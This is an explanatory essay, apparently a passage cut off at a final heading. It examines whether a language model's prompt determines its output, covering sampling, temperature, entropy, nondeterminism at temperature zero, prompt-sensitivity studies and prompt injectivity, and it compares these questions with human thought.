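# Is a language model's output determined by its prompt, and is human thought any different?

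## How a language model turns a prompt into text, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which words are likely to follow the text it is given, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model by itself produces nothing until someone gives it text, and its output depends on that text. Some people conclude that such a program merely reacts and therefore understands nothing. Others reply that humans also merely react to whatever reaches them through their eyes, ears and the rest of their bodies.

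Subscribers to extropy-chat, a transhumanist mailing list, argued about this in March 2023. Tymes (2023), in *LLM's cannot be concious*, held that consciousness requires volition and initiative, and that "mere reacting, as LLMs do" is not enough. Jason Resch replied that brains, too, only react to stimuli, including the signals that one part of a brain sends to another. Tymes agreed, but he thought the difference was that people receive a great variety of stimuli almost constantly, while a model receives text only when somebody sends it. Resch saw little difference between text and the input from an eye or an ear, since both are outside signals for a neural network to interpret. He cited Paul Bach-y-Rita's experiments on sensory substitution, in which one sense stands in for another. Tymes replied that those experiments replace one stream of input with another, and that both are usually present.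 He allowed that a model left running and connected to a robot's sensors might escape his objection, though he would no longer call the result only a language model.

Both men took the mechanism for granted. It is simple enough to follow step by step.

### From text to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can also be split inconsistently. For GPT-3, 940 is one token but 941 is two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models can struggle with sums of several digits. Splitting words into pieces is a compromise that keeps the vocabulary small enough for efficient computing while still covering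 rare words in many languages.

The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and mixes in information about the token's position. A stack of layers transforms these vectors in sequence. Each layer includes an operation called attention, which updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "it" can come to reflect which earlier noun "it" stands for. After the last layer, the model computes a score for how well each token in its vocabulary fits as the next one.

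All these operations depend on the weights, the numbers the model uses to multiply and add. Millière and Buckner put the number of weights between ten billion and a trillion. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, compares these with the token that actually follows, and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of such steps, the model can continue text fluently. Later rounds of training use instructions with suitable responses, as well as pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. These rounds turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

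The scores still have to become probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through an example with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model has computed a score of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The conversion uses a function with the name softmax:

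pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ its probability. The sum under the line runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Greek letter τ stands for the temperature, a setting outside the weights that changes how the probabilities spread. At a temperature of 1 the formula uses the scores unaltered. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between scores, so that the favourite gains at the expense of the rest, and higher ones flatten them. For the four tokens, Jurafsky and Martin's figures are these:

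| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The computation up to this point involves no chance. It produces a list of token probabilities, and the system must then pick one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Given the same text and model, it always generates the same string, as Jurafsky and Martin note, but the prose is generic and often repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities.

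The draw can be pictured as a line from 0 to 1, on which each of the four tokens covers a stretch as long as its probability. At a temperature of 1, "all" covers the line up to 0.44, "the" covers it from there to 0.77, and the other two tokens share the rest. The next token is the one whose stretch contains a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.60, the next token is "the". At a temperature of 0.1, "all" covers everything up to 0.95, so the same number gives "all". The random number comes from a generator, a small program that computes a series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same series and the same draws.

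The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. From the second token onward, the model is working partly from its own output. If the first draw gives "all", the model next scores candidates to follow "So long and thanks for all", and "the" becomes by far the most likely. If the first draw gives "the", the sentence has to continue differently.

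### What a prompt contains

In everyday use, a prompt is whatever the user types, and Jurafsky and Martin define it in roughly that way. A wider definition that covers all the text a model receives before it writes is more useful for the dispute, because the scores depend on all of that text. In a working product, the user's last message is often a small part of it.

Some of the rest is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company or developer puts before the user's words without displaying it. It assigns the model a role and sets the tone. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes instructions to give short answers to very simple questions and to keep a warm tone in emotional conversations. When a user asks that model for the capital of France, the question is a few words at the end of a much longer text.

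The prompt also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model has no other record of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, describes a model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing its weights. A chatbot seems to remember what its user said a minute ago only because the software around the model adds the earlier exchange to the new prompt without showing it. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the programmer's software by default sends the full conversation again with every request. Programmers may write the earlier replies themselves, and the model processes an invented reply in the same way as a real one. Anthropic also has a trial feature that stores the conversation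 on its own servers, so that each request need include only the new messages, but the weights still don't change.

The prompt can also include text from outside the conversation. Many current products wrap the model in what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls other programs. In retrieval augmentation, the system looks up passages in a source such as Wikipedia or a corporate database and adds them to the prompt. The model can also use tools, for instance by writing a short Python program. The harness has an interpreter run the program and gives the result to the model as more text to continue from. A harness can repeat this cycle many times without a person typing anything in between.

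The list also includes the model's own reasoning text. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer asks the model which of three words is Latin for "ant" and tells it to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The visible answer is "C", but the reply counts as 32 tokens of output because the model reasoned first. By default, the programmer does not see this reasoning. If the model is in the middle of using a tool, the programmer's software must send the reasoning back unaltered with the next request.

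A model will often answer a multiple-choice question better if the prompt first gives two solved questions. Researchers call this in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin stress that it does not change the model's weights, only the text and the model's temporary internal activity. The weights also stay the same in systems with a longer memory. In Reflexion, a design described by Van Duijn and colleagues, the harness stores lessons from failed attempts for use in later calls. Developers can change the weights by training the model further, but that is separate from answering a prompt. Without such training, any information about the present case that the model is to use must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

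### The two arguments

The case against understanding starts from this picture. A month after the exchange on the mailing list, invicta (2023), in *Why INPUT driven AI will never be intelligent*, complained on a philosophy forum that current AI was "simply reactionary to human questions, inputs and demands". Another member pointed to AutoGPT, a program that has a model prompt itself, and invicta answered that its objectives were still narrow ones in the service of human demands. Tymes had denied that models are conscious, and invicta denied that they can be intelligent. Others deny understanding, and in that version the reasoning, the argument from determination, has three steps:

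1. A language model's input fixes its output.
2. Output that the input fixes does not show understanding.
3. So the model does not understand.

The first premise is a claim about machinery, though "fixes" can mean several different things. The second is a general claim about understanding, and nothing in it is peculiar to computers. That generality is what the reply exploits. Resch's answer to Tymes, carried over from consciousness to understanding, becomes the human parallel:

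1. Input fixes human thought as well.
2. Human beings understand.
3. So premise 2 of the argument from determination is false.

Resch's argument needs a broader meaning of "input" than the first argument, where it is text that arrives from outside the model. Resch's stimuli include what happens inside the brain, and without these it would be much harder to say that a person thinking in a quiet room is reacting to anything. Tymes accepted that brains only react but kept his conclusion by requiring input that keeps arriving without anyone having to send it, which neither list mentions.

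The human parallel challenges only one premise, so a person could accept all of it and still deny on other grounds that language models understand anything. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes one camp of researchers who argue that models have no experience or mental model of the world, so training on text has given them the form of language without the meaning. For them, a model can learn the word "tickle" but lacks the sensation that teaches people what a tickle is. Researchers in the opposite camp held that the models of the day already understood a wide range of concepts. A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent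 did not.

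## What it can mean to say that the prompt determines the output

The argument from determination starts from the premise that a language model's input fixes its output. This could mean at least five things, some true and some false, and they have to be checked in different ways.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone fixes the output. | False |
| At a given temperature, the prompt and the weights fix the probability of every possible output. | True by construction |
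| The full specification (prompt, weights, sampling settings, seed and exact arithmetic) fixes the exact text. | True by construction |
| Whoever writes the prompt can steer the model to any text they choose. | A matter for measurement |
| The prompt explains the text. | A matter for measurement, once "explains" has a definition |

A computer repeats its output when the full specification, including the random seed, stays the same. This does not show that the user's prompt alone determined the output, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

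### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and that it computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them from some prompt. At a temperature of 1, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Repeating either calculation gives the same probabilities.

The same holds for whole replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt, and treats a change of temperature as in effect a change of model.

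The prompt and the weights therefore fix the odds, and it is possible to calculate how much they leave open. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a measure in 1948 under the name of entropy:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The logarithm is large for unlikely tokens and small for likely ones, and the formula averages it over the tokens according to their probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the three terms are 0.39 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.31 for C, which add up to 1.20 bits. This measures the uncertainty of an observer who knows the three probabilities but has not yet seen the token. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the best code for reporting outcomes uses, on average, at least as many binary digits as the entropy and at most one more. Here, a code that writes A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11 needs an average of 1.33 digits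 per token. If the three tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.58 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, it is only 0.64 bits, because A is then so probable that seeing it gives the observer little information.

If the seed is fixed and the first number the generator produces from it is 0.40, the next token is A on every run with that seed, because A covers the line from 0 to 0.665. Given that seed, A has a probability of 1 and the entropy is zero. *Heads or Tails* (2025) makes the general point that if the random numbers count as another outside input, the sampling step becomes a deterministic function, and so does the generation of the whole text.

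The specification has to include the exact arithmetic because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score, and this can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. If a machine takes its random numbers from a physical device that has no seed, the specification has to include a record of those numbers instead.

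The prompt alone does not determine the output, because another model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a second model's weights produce scores of 0, 2 and 1, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.090 for A, 0.665 for B and 0.245 for C. The random number 0.40, which gave A before, now gives B. Greedy decoding, which uses no random number, also gives A from the first model and B from the second. The entropy is 1.20 bits for both models, so their outputs are equally uncertain even though the models favour different answers.

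An observer might know the prompt but not which of the two models received it, and think either equally likely. For this observer, the probabilities are the averages, 0.378, 0.455 and 0.167, and the entropy is 1.48 bits. The entropy drops to 1.20 bits when the observer learns which model it was, and to zero when the observer also learns the seed. These are conditional entropies, which measure the uncertainty that remains once certain facts are known. With real models, the first entropy has no natural value, because nobody has a list of all the models that might have received a prompt, with the odds of each.

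### Where the content of an answer comes from

Entropy also ignores what any particular text contains, since it depends only on probabilities. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but, as Grünwald and Vitányi quote him, he did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel. In the 1960s he worked out a different measure that applies to single objects. The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length of the shortest computer program that, given y as input, prints x and then stops. If y contains x, the program can be a short instruction to copy it, but if y is no help, the program has to contain x itself, compressed as far as its regularities allow.

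A model given the ten-word request "Prove in full that there are infinitely many prime numbers" replies with a 500-token proof. The proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together, adds one, and shows that the result must have a prime factor missing from the list. The request contains the theorem but none of these steps.

Given the prompt, the weights, the settings and the seed, this reply needs almost no further description. A program of a few lines can run the model and print the output, and it would be no longer if the output were a fifty-page proof. Without the seed, the program must also specify which tokens the sampler picked, which takes about 600 bits at 1.2 bits per token, as in the example above. But if the sampler used a 64-bit seed, adding those 64 bits is enough. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator which stretches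 a short seed into a long series adds no entropy. Beckers distinguishes two readings of a model that match these two numbers. On the literal reading, the model is a deterministic machine with a generator inside, which corresponds to 64 bits. On the idealised reading, each token is chosen truly at random, which corresponds to 600 bits.

Given the prompt alone, the description is long, because the program must contain either the proof or something that can write it, such as a model's weights. The request has ten words, while even the smallest models in Millière and Buckner's range have ten billion weights. Nearly all the content of the proof therefore comes from the weights, and through them from the model's training text. If the user instead pastes in a page and asks the model to repeat it, the prompt supplies almost everything.

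This reasoning has a weak spot, because a short program could eventually find a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes by checking every possible string of symbols, in order of length, against the rules of logic. The description length of some proof, given the request and the rules, is therefore small, even though the search would take too long for anyone to finish it. The proof that the model wrote, with its own route and wording, would be one of a vast number, and specifying it would again take many bits.

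Finzi and colleagues see a general defect in Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information. Both assume unlimited computing power, and under both, a deterministic process cannot add a meaningful amount of information. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge by reasoning from axioms. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, started with the rules and a short learning algorithm, but no human games to study. It ended with megabytes of weights and superhuman play, though by the older measures it had learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose measures for observers with limited computing time, under which a deterministic computation can create information. A further description length near zero therefore means that nobody needs to supply anything more, but it doesn't measure how much computation it takes to get from the specification to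 the text.

### Steering a model and explaining its text

A user who pastes in a page and asks for it back steers the model to a chosen text, but only by supplying that text. The claim about steering is stronger because it covers any text, including one the model would otherwise be very unlikely to write. It does not follow from the claim that the full specification fixes the output.

One reason is that a function need not produce every possible result. If no prompt gives C the highest score, greedy decoding will never produce C. Sampling can produce C after any prompt, because softmax gives every token some probability, but that probability can be tiny. At a temperature of 0.5, if the scores stayed the same from one token to the next, the three-token model would write ten Cs in a row about once in a billion billion attempts.

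Another reason is that a suitable prompt might exist without anyone being able to find it. Finzi and colleagues discuss one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers believe, practically impossible to run backwards. The input of such a function completely determines its output, but someone who wants a particular output has no practical way to find an input that produces it. Nobody has shown that language models are like this in general, but the example shows that a prompt could determine the output without letting the user control it. In most products, the user also writes only part of the prompt, and the company's hidden instructions may conflict with the user's. Experiments are needed to establish how far users can steer the output in practice.

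To say that the prompt explains a text may mean that the model would have written something else if the prompt had been different. Beckers gives the example of a user who asks a model for its favourite colour and gets the answer "Blue". At a temperature of zero, one can find out what the model would have replied to a question about its favourite food by asking it. With sampling, a new run uses new random numbers, which may be responsible for some of the difference between the two answers.

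Some researchers therefore keep the random numbers the same and change only the prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses a sampler whose only source of chance is a random number added to each token's score. The sampler picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose tokens A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.3, 1.9 and −0.4. The totals are 2.3, 2.9 and −0.4, so the sampler picks B. If a change in the prompt raises A's score to 3 and the random numbers stay the same, A's total becomes 3.3 and the sampler picks A. The new token is due to the prompt, since only the prompt was changed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. The system changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the stored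 random numbers, which produces a version that resembles the original but is written for a different score.

Beckers objects that the result depends on the sampling method as well as on the model's probabilities, and the three-token model supports his objection. Suppose the original prompt gave C. In the Gumbel method, raising A's score can change C to A but never to B, because B was already behind C and neither of their totals has changed. Sampling with the line from 0 to 1 can change C to B. A random number of 0.95 gives C under the original probabilities, but once they change to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the same number gives B. For any given prompt, both methods produce each token with the same probability, yet they can lead to different conclusions about what the model would have written under another prompt. Beckers also imagines a system that takes its seed from the clock, so that the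 most likely answer to the other prompt would depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday. He prefers to treat the draw as true chance. On this view, the prompt accounts for the probabilities, and there is no further fact about which token the same draw would have given under another prompt.

Prompts can also explain outputs in the sense that differences between prompts account for a share of the differences among many texts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times. An automatic system scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. Differences between prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in originality, differences between models for 41 per cent, and specific combinations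 of model and prompt for 12 per cent. The rest was variation between identical runs. Prompts accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the number of ideas, and models for 51 per cent.

These shares depend on the experiment as much as on the models. All ten prompts asked for the same thing, and none asked for a particular number of ideas, as Haase and colleagues acknowledge. If one prompt had demanded exactly five ideas, the prompts' share of the variation in the number of ideas would have been larger. Haase and colleagues also count the companies' default settings and hidden system prompts as part of the model. Under the wide definition of a prompt, some of the variation they attribute to the models is therefore due to the prompt.

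The template of a prompt, which is the standard wording around the question, may matter more than the question itself. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) calculates how much each contributes to variation in the scores for the next token. The template contributed more in every model tested except the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. That result concerns scores for a single token, and a small shift in scores need not change the answer.

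### The same claims about a person

A person's answer depends on their memory and the state of their brain, much as a model's output depends on its weights, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the response in either case. Two friends who hear the same question, such as "What should we have for dinner?", will often give different answers.

The comparison is less exact than it seems, because input and internal state are divided differently in models and people. A model's prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation, and its weights do not change while it answers. A person holds the earlier turns in memory, and hearing a question alters the brain that will answer it, so asking the same person twice is never an exact repetition. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, note that researchers can go back to the same model and change one detail of an experiment, "a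 luxury that human studies do not have". They add that a model can be made almost deterministic.

By design, a model's prompt and weights fix the probabilities of its outputs, and a programmer with access to the model can print them. Nobody can do this for a person. The claim that a question and the state of a person's brain fix the probabilities of her answers assumes that what she says depends only on physical conditions, under laws that give each outcome a definite chance. Those conditions would have to include everything else that reaches her senses while she answers. A dualist, who holds that the mind is not physical, could reject that assumption.

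The claim that a full specification fixes her exact words needs the stronger assumption that the laws of physics allow only one outcome. Beckers quotes Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causes, on settings in which randomness arises "owing merely to our ignorance of the underlying boundary conditions". A sampler with a hidden seed is such a setting, and engineers know this because they built it. Whether a human brain is one depends on physics. Quantum mechanics, on its usual interpretation, gives only probabilities for some events, and whether those events affect what people say is a further question. If they do, a person is in this respect like a model that takes its random numbers from a physical device, so chance of that kind would not by itself distinguish people from models.

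The remaining claims also apply to people, and applying them requires no assumption about determinism. A questioner can often steer a person, for instance by asking them to repeat a sentence, and experiments are again needed to find out how far this goes. Researchers can ask many people several versions of a question and work out how much of the variation in the answers is due to the wording. The ten-word request for a proof contains just as little of the proof when a mathematician receives it, and the mathematician's education and memory supply the rest.

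The argument from determination therefore works only if "input" is defined as broadly as in Resch's reply. Its first premise is true if the input includes the weights and the seed, but the weights account for most of the difference between models. A critic who counts the weights as input cannot then say that the output comes only from what the user typed. Resch's premise also requires deterministic physics if it is to cover a person's exact words.

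## How far the same prompt gives the same output in practice

A model at a temperature of zero often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes one test. The company's engineers gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up 78 times.

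All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Why a model varies at a temperature of zero

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of an addition depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

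Thinking Machines rejects a common explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next. Many engineers blame the graphics chips that run the models. These chips have many cores working at the same time, and if each core adds its result to a total when it finishes, the order depends on chance. But the software that runs language models hardly ever adds numbers in that way, and when Thinking Machines had its engineers repeat one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

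In their own explanation, a server processes requests from many users together because the chips are more efficient that way, and the size of this batch varies with traffic. In a large batch, each core can add up one sum from beginning to end. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, has several cores add them up, and then adds the partial results. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the scores for the next token.

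Such a difference changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the Feynman test, the replies first diverged at the 103rd token, and later near-ties presumably split them further.

The text a user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Only the size of the batch matters, so the content of other people's requests does not affect the reply. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies. The full specification, which includes the order of the additions, still determines the text, but on an ordinary server that order depends on how many requests other users send.

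The engineers also repaired the fault by rewriting the three operations in which the model adds up long series of numbers, so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the size of the batch. After that, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, they sent 1,000 requests for short texts to a smaller Qwen model on a single chip. The usual software took 26 seconds, their first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the usual software. They had not put much work into making their version faster.

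Most users have little reason to accept that trade-off. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) mentions two later methods for reducing the variation, LLM-42 and CoRun. But it argues that an organisation can run a dependable process without making every model call repeatable, as long as it keeps variation inside the model from changing the official state of the process.

### Different texts and different answers

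Two replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured both kinds of difference. They took five models of the time, among them GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, and gave them eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college mathematics, accounting and European history. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and ran every test ten times. The figures for GPT-4o, with a few solved examples in the prompt, show how far apart the two measures can be:

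| Task | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs | Questions with the same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Choosing a humorous change to a film or band name | 95.2% | 0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

On some tasks, a model's best run scored up to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. Answers to individual questions varied more than these scores did, because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others in the total. Of the 100 questions in college mathematics, the model Mixtral answered 75 correctly in at least one run but only 3 in all ten. Atil and colleagues also found that longer replies varied more, which fits the near-tie explanation, since each additional token is another chance for a near-tie. When they ran the smallest Llama model on their own machines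 without the usual time-saving methods, its output was the same on every run.

A more recent paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), reports lower figures. When a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding, one answer was correct and the other wrong in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how much the services have improved.

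This variation has little bearing on whether models understand anything. Rounding errors are not a sign of initiative, and fixing the arithmetic doesn't change how much a model understands.

### Prompt wording, choice of model and chance

Chance affects the output more when sampling is switched on, as it is in most products. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares this effect with that of rewording the question. At a temperature of 0.7, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the question was reworded than when it was repeated word for word. The one exception was a small Llama model on a set of questions it answered correctly only about 1 per cent of the time, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

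The study also compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. With five wordings, the model was more likely to be right at least once and less likely to be right every time. Developers who test a model by repeating one prompt will therefore underestimate what it can do and overestimate how reliable it is for users who word the prompt differently.

In the plastic-bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, differences between prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in originality, but the effect depended on the kind of rewording. Four of the ten prompts changed only the surface of the basic request, by using synonyms, rearranging the information, adding spelling mistakes or forbidding titles and colons, and the ideas were about as original as before. Three other prompts made the ideas more original. One told the model that it was the most creative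 person on the planet, another asked it to think across domains such as art, survival and science fiction, and the third told it to avoid generic ideas. If the experiment had included only the surface changes, the prompt would presumably have accounted for much less of the variation.

Trivial changes to a prompt can still have unintended effects. With colons banned, 99.99 per cent of the models' ideas contained none. Many of the models normally write an idea as a title, a colon and a description. Without this format, they produced fewer ideas and repeated themselves more. Over a hundred ideas were exact duplicates of common ones, such as building a miniature greenhouse.

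Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in originality and 34 per cent of the variation in the number of ideas. Some models depended on the prompt more than others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality under all ten prompts, while xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt flattered its creativity but as low as eleventh of twelve under others.

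Many earlier studies can't separate these influences. Haase and colleagues note that tests of rewording have reported dramatic swings in performance but typically ran each version of a prompt only once. Any difference between two versions could therefore be due to chance. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how changing prompts affects the correctness of answers, treats its figure for the prompt's effect as an upper limit. Researchers also don't agree on which changes count as rewording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task and answer format, which would exclude the ban on colons.

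Differences between prompts can account for only a modest share of the variation in output, even when the prompts contain completely different material. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same set of texts on qualities such as integrity. Each text was part of the prompt and would ideally determine the score. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in scores. Another 33 per cent came from some providers' models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. The remaining 32 per cent combined differences in how models scored particular texts with variation the analysis left unexplained. For one measure, the ratio of specific to general statements, the texts accounted for only 4 per cent.

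### When different models give the same answer

Open questions can have the opposite result, with many models giving similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, and warned that such uniformity could harm human creativity in the long term.

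Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. In a set of answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as one dominant image and many rare ones, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. They also tried eleven other topics, and answers about time were among the least varied.

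Their main objection is to how Jiang's team measured similarity. The team had a program turn each answer into a vector and counted two answers as very similar if their vectors scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the team used answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, because they shared a subject and a style. The pairs from Jiang's study did so two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so we can't tell whether the models are more uniform than a group of human writers would be.

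The river comes from training, since the prompt doesn't mention one. The image is old and common, and the models most likely all learned it from similar collections of text. Although their weights differ, they favour the same image, so it makes little difference which model receives a request like this. The prompt does affect how often the models choose it, since Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied answers by changing the prompt.

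### What the prompt leaves behind inside the model

A model computes its scores for the next token from a single vector at the last position of the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) asked whether two different prompts can produce the same vector. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. Many researchers had assumed that language models are not injective, because several of their individual operations discard information.

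The proof treats the weights as the variable. Take any two different prompts, s and s′, and consider the squared distance between their final vectors:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights and r for the final vector. If h(θ) is zero, the two prompts collide. The operations in a model of the usual design are smooth enough, in a precise mathematical sense, that either h is zero for every setting of the weights, or the settings where it is zero form a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has no chance of falling exactly on a given line. Nikolaou and colleagues exclude the first possibility by constructing one setting that gives the two prompts different final vectors. In that setting, the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs between the prompts.

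Training starts from random weights, so any two different prompts initially have different vectors with probability 1. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so this holds for all pairs together. Training doesn't undo it, because each update can stretch or bend the range of possible weights but can't compress it into the zero-volume set of weights that give different prompts the same vector.

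The proof assumes exact numbers, but real computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six models for collisions, meaning different prompts that produce the same vector. They made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and collections of computer code, and found none. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each one with every possible next token. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, though in the hardest cases the vectors moved closer together as prompts got longer and rounding got coarser.

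If a model's internal vectors keep all the information in the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a program, SIPIT, that does this using the model's weights and its vectors for every position in the prompt. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces the right vector. It keeps that token and finds the next ones in the same way. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. They conclude that, for the purposes of privacy law, a company that stores such vectors is in effect storing what its users typed.

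*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines how to extend the proof from the final vector to the list of token probabilities. If the numbers were computed exactly, two different prompts would almost never give exactly the same list, even if they differed only by a comma or a spelling mistake.

None of this carries over to the text the model writes. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?" lead to different vectors and probabilities but the same answer, "Paris", so nobody can tell from the answer which question was asked. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that searching for an input with nearly the same output will not, in general, find one that resembles the original input.

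Injectivity is also different from determination. The argument from determination depends on each input leading to one output, whereas the theorem implies that each internal state comes from only one prompt. The theorem removes one possible reason for denying that the model understands, namely that it discards part of what it reads. But a photocopy also preserves a whole page, and the theorem does not show how the model uses the information.

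### Which outputs a prompt can reach

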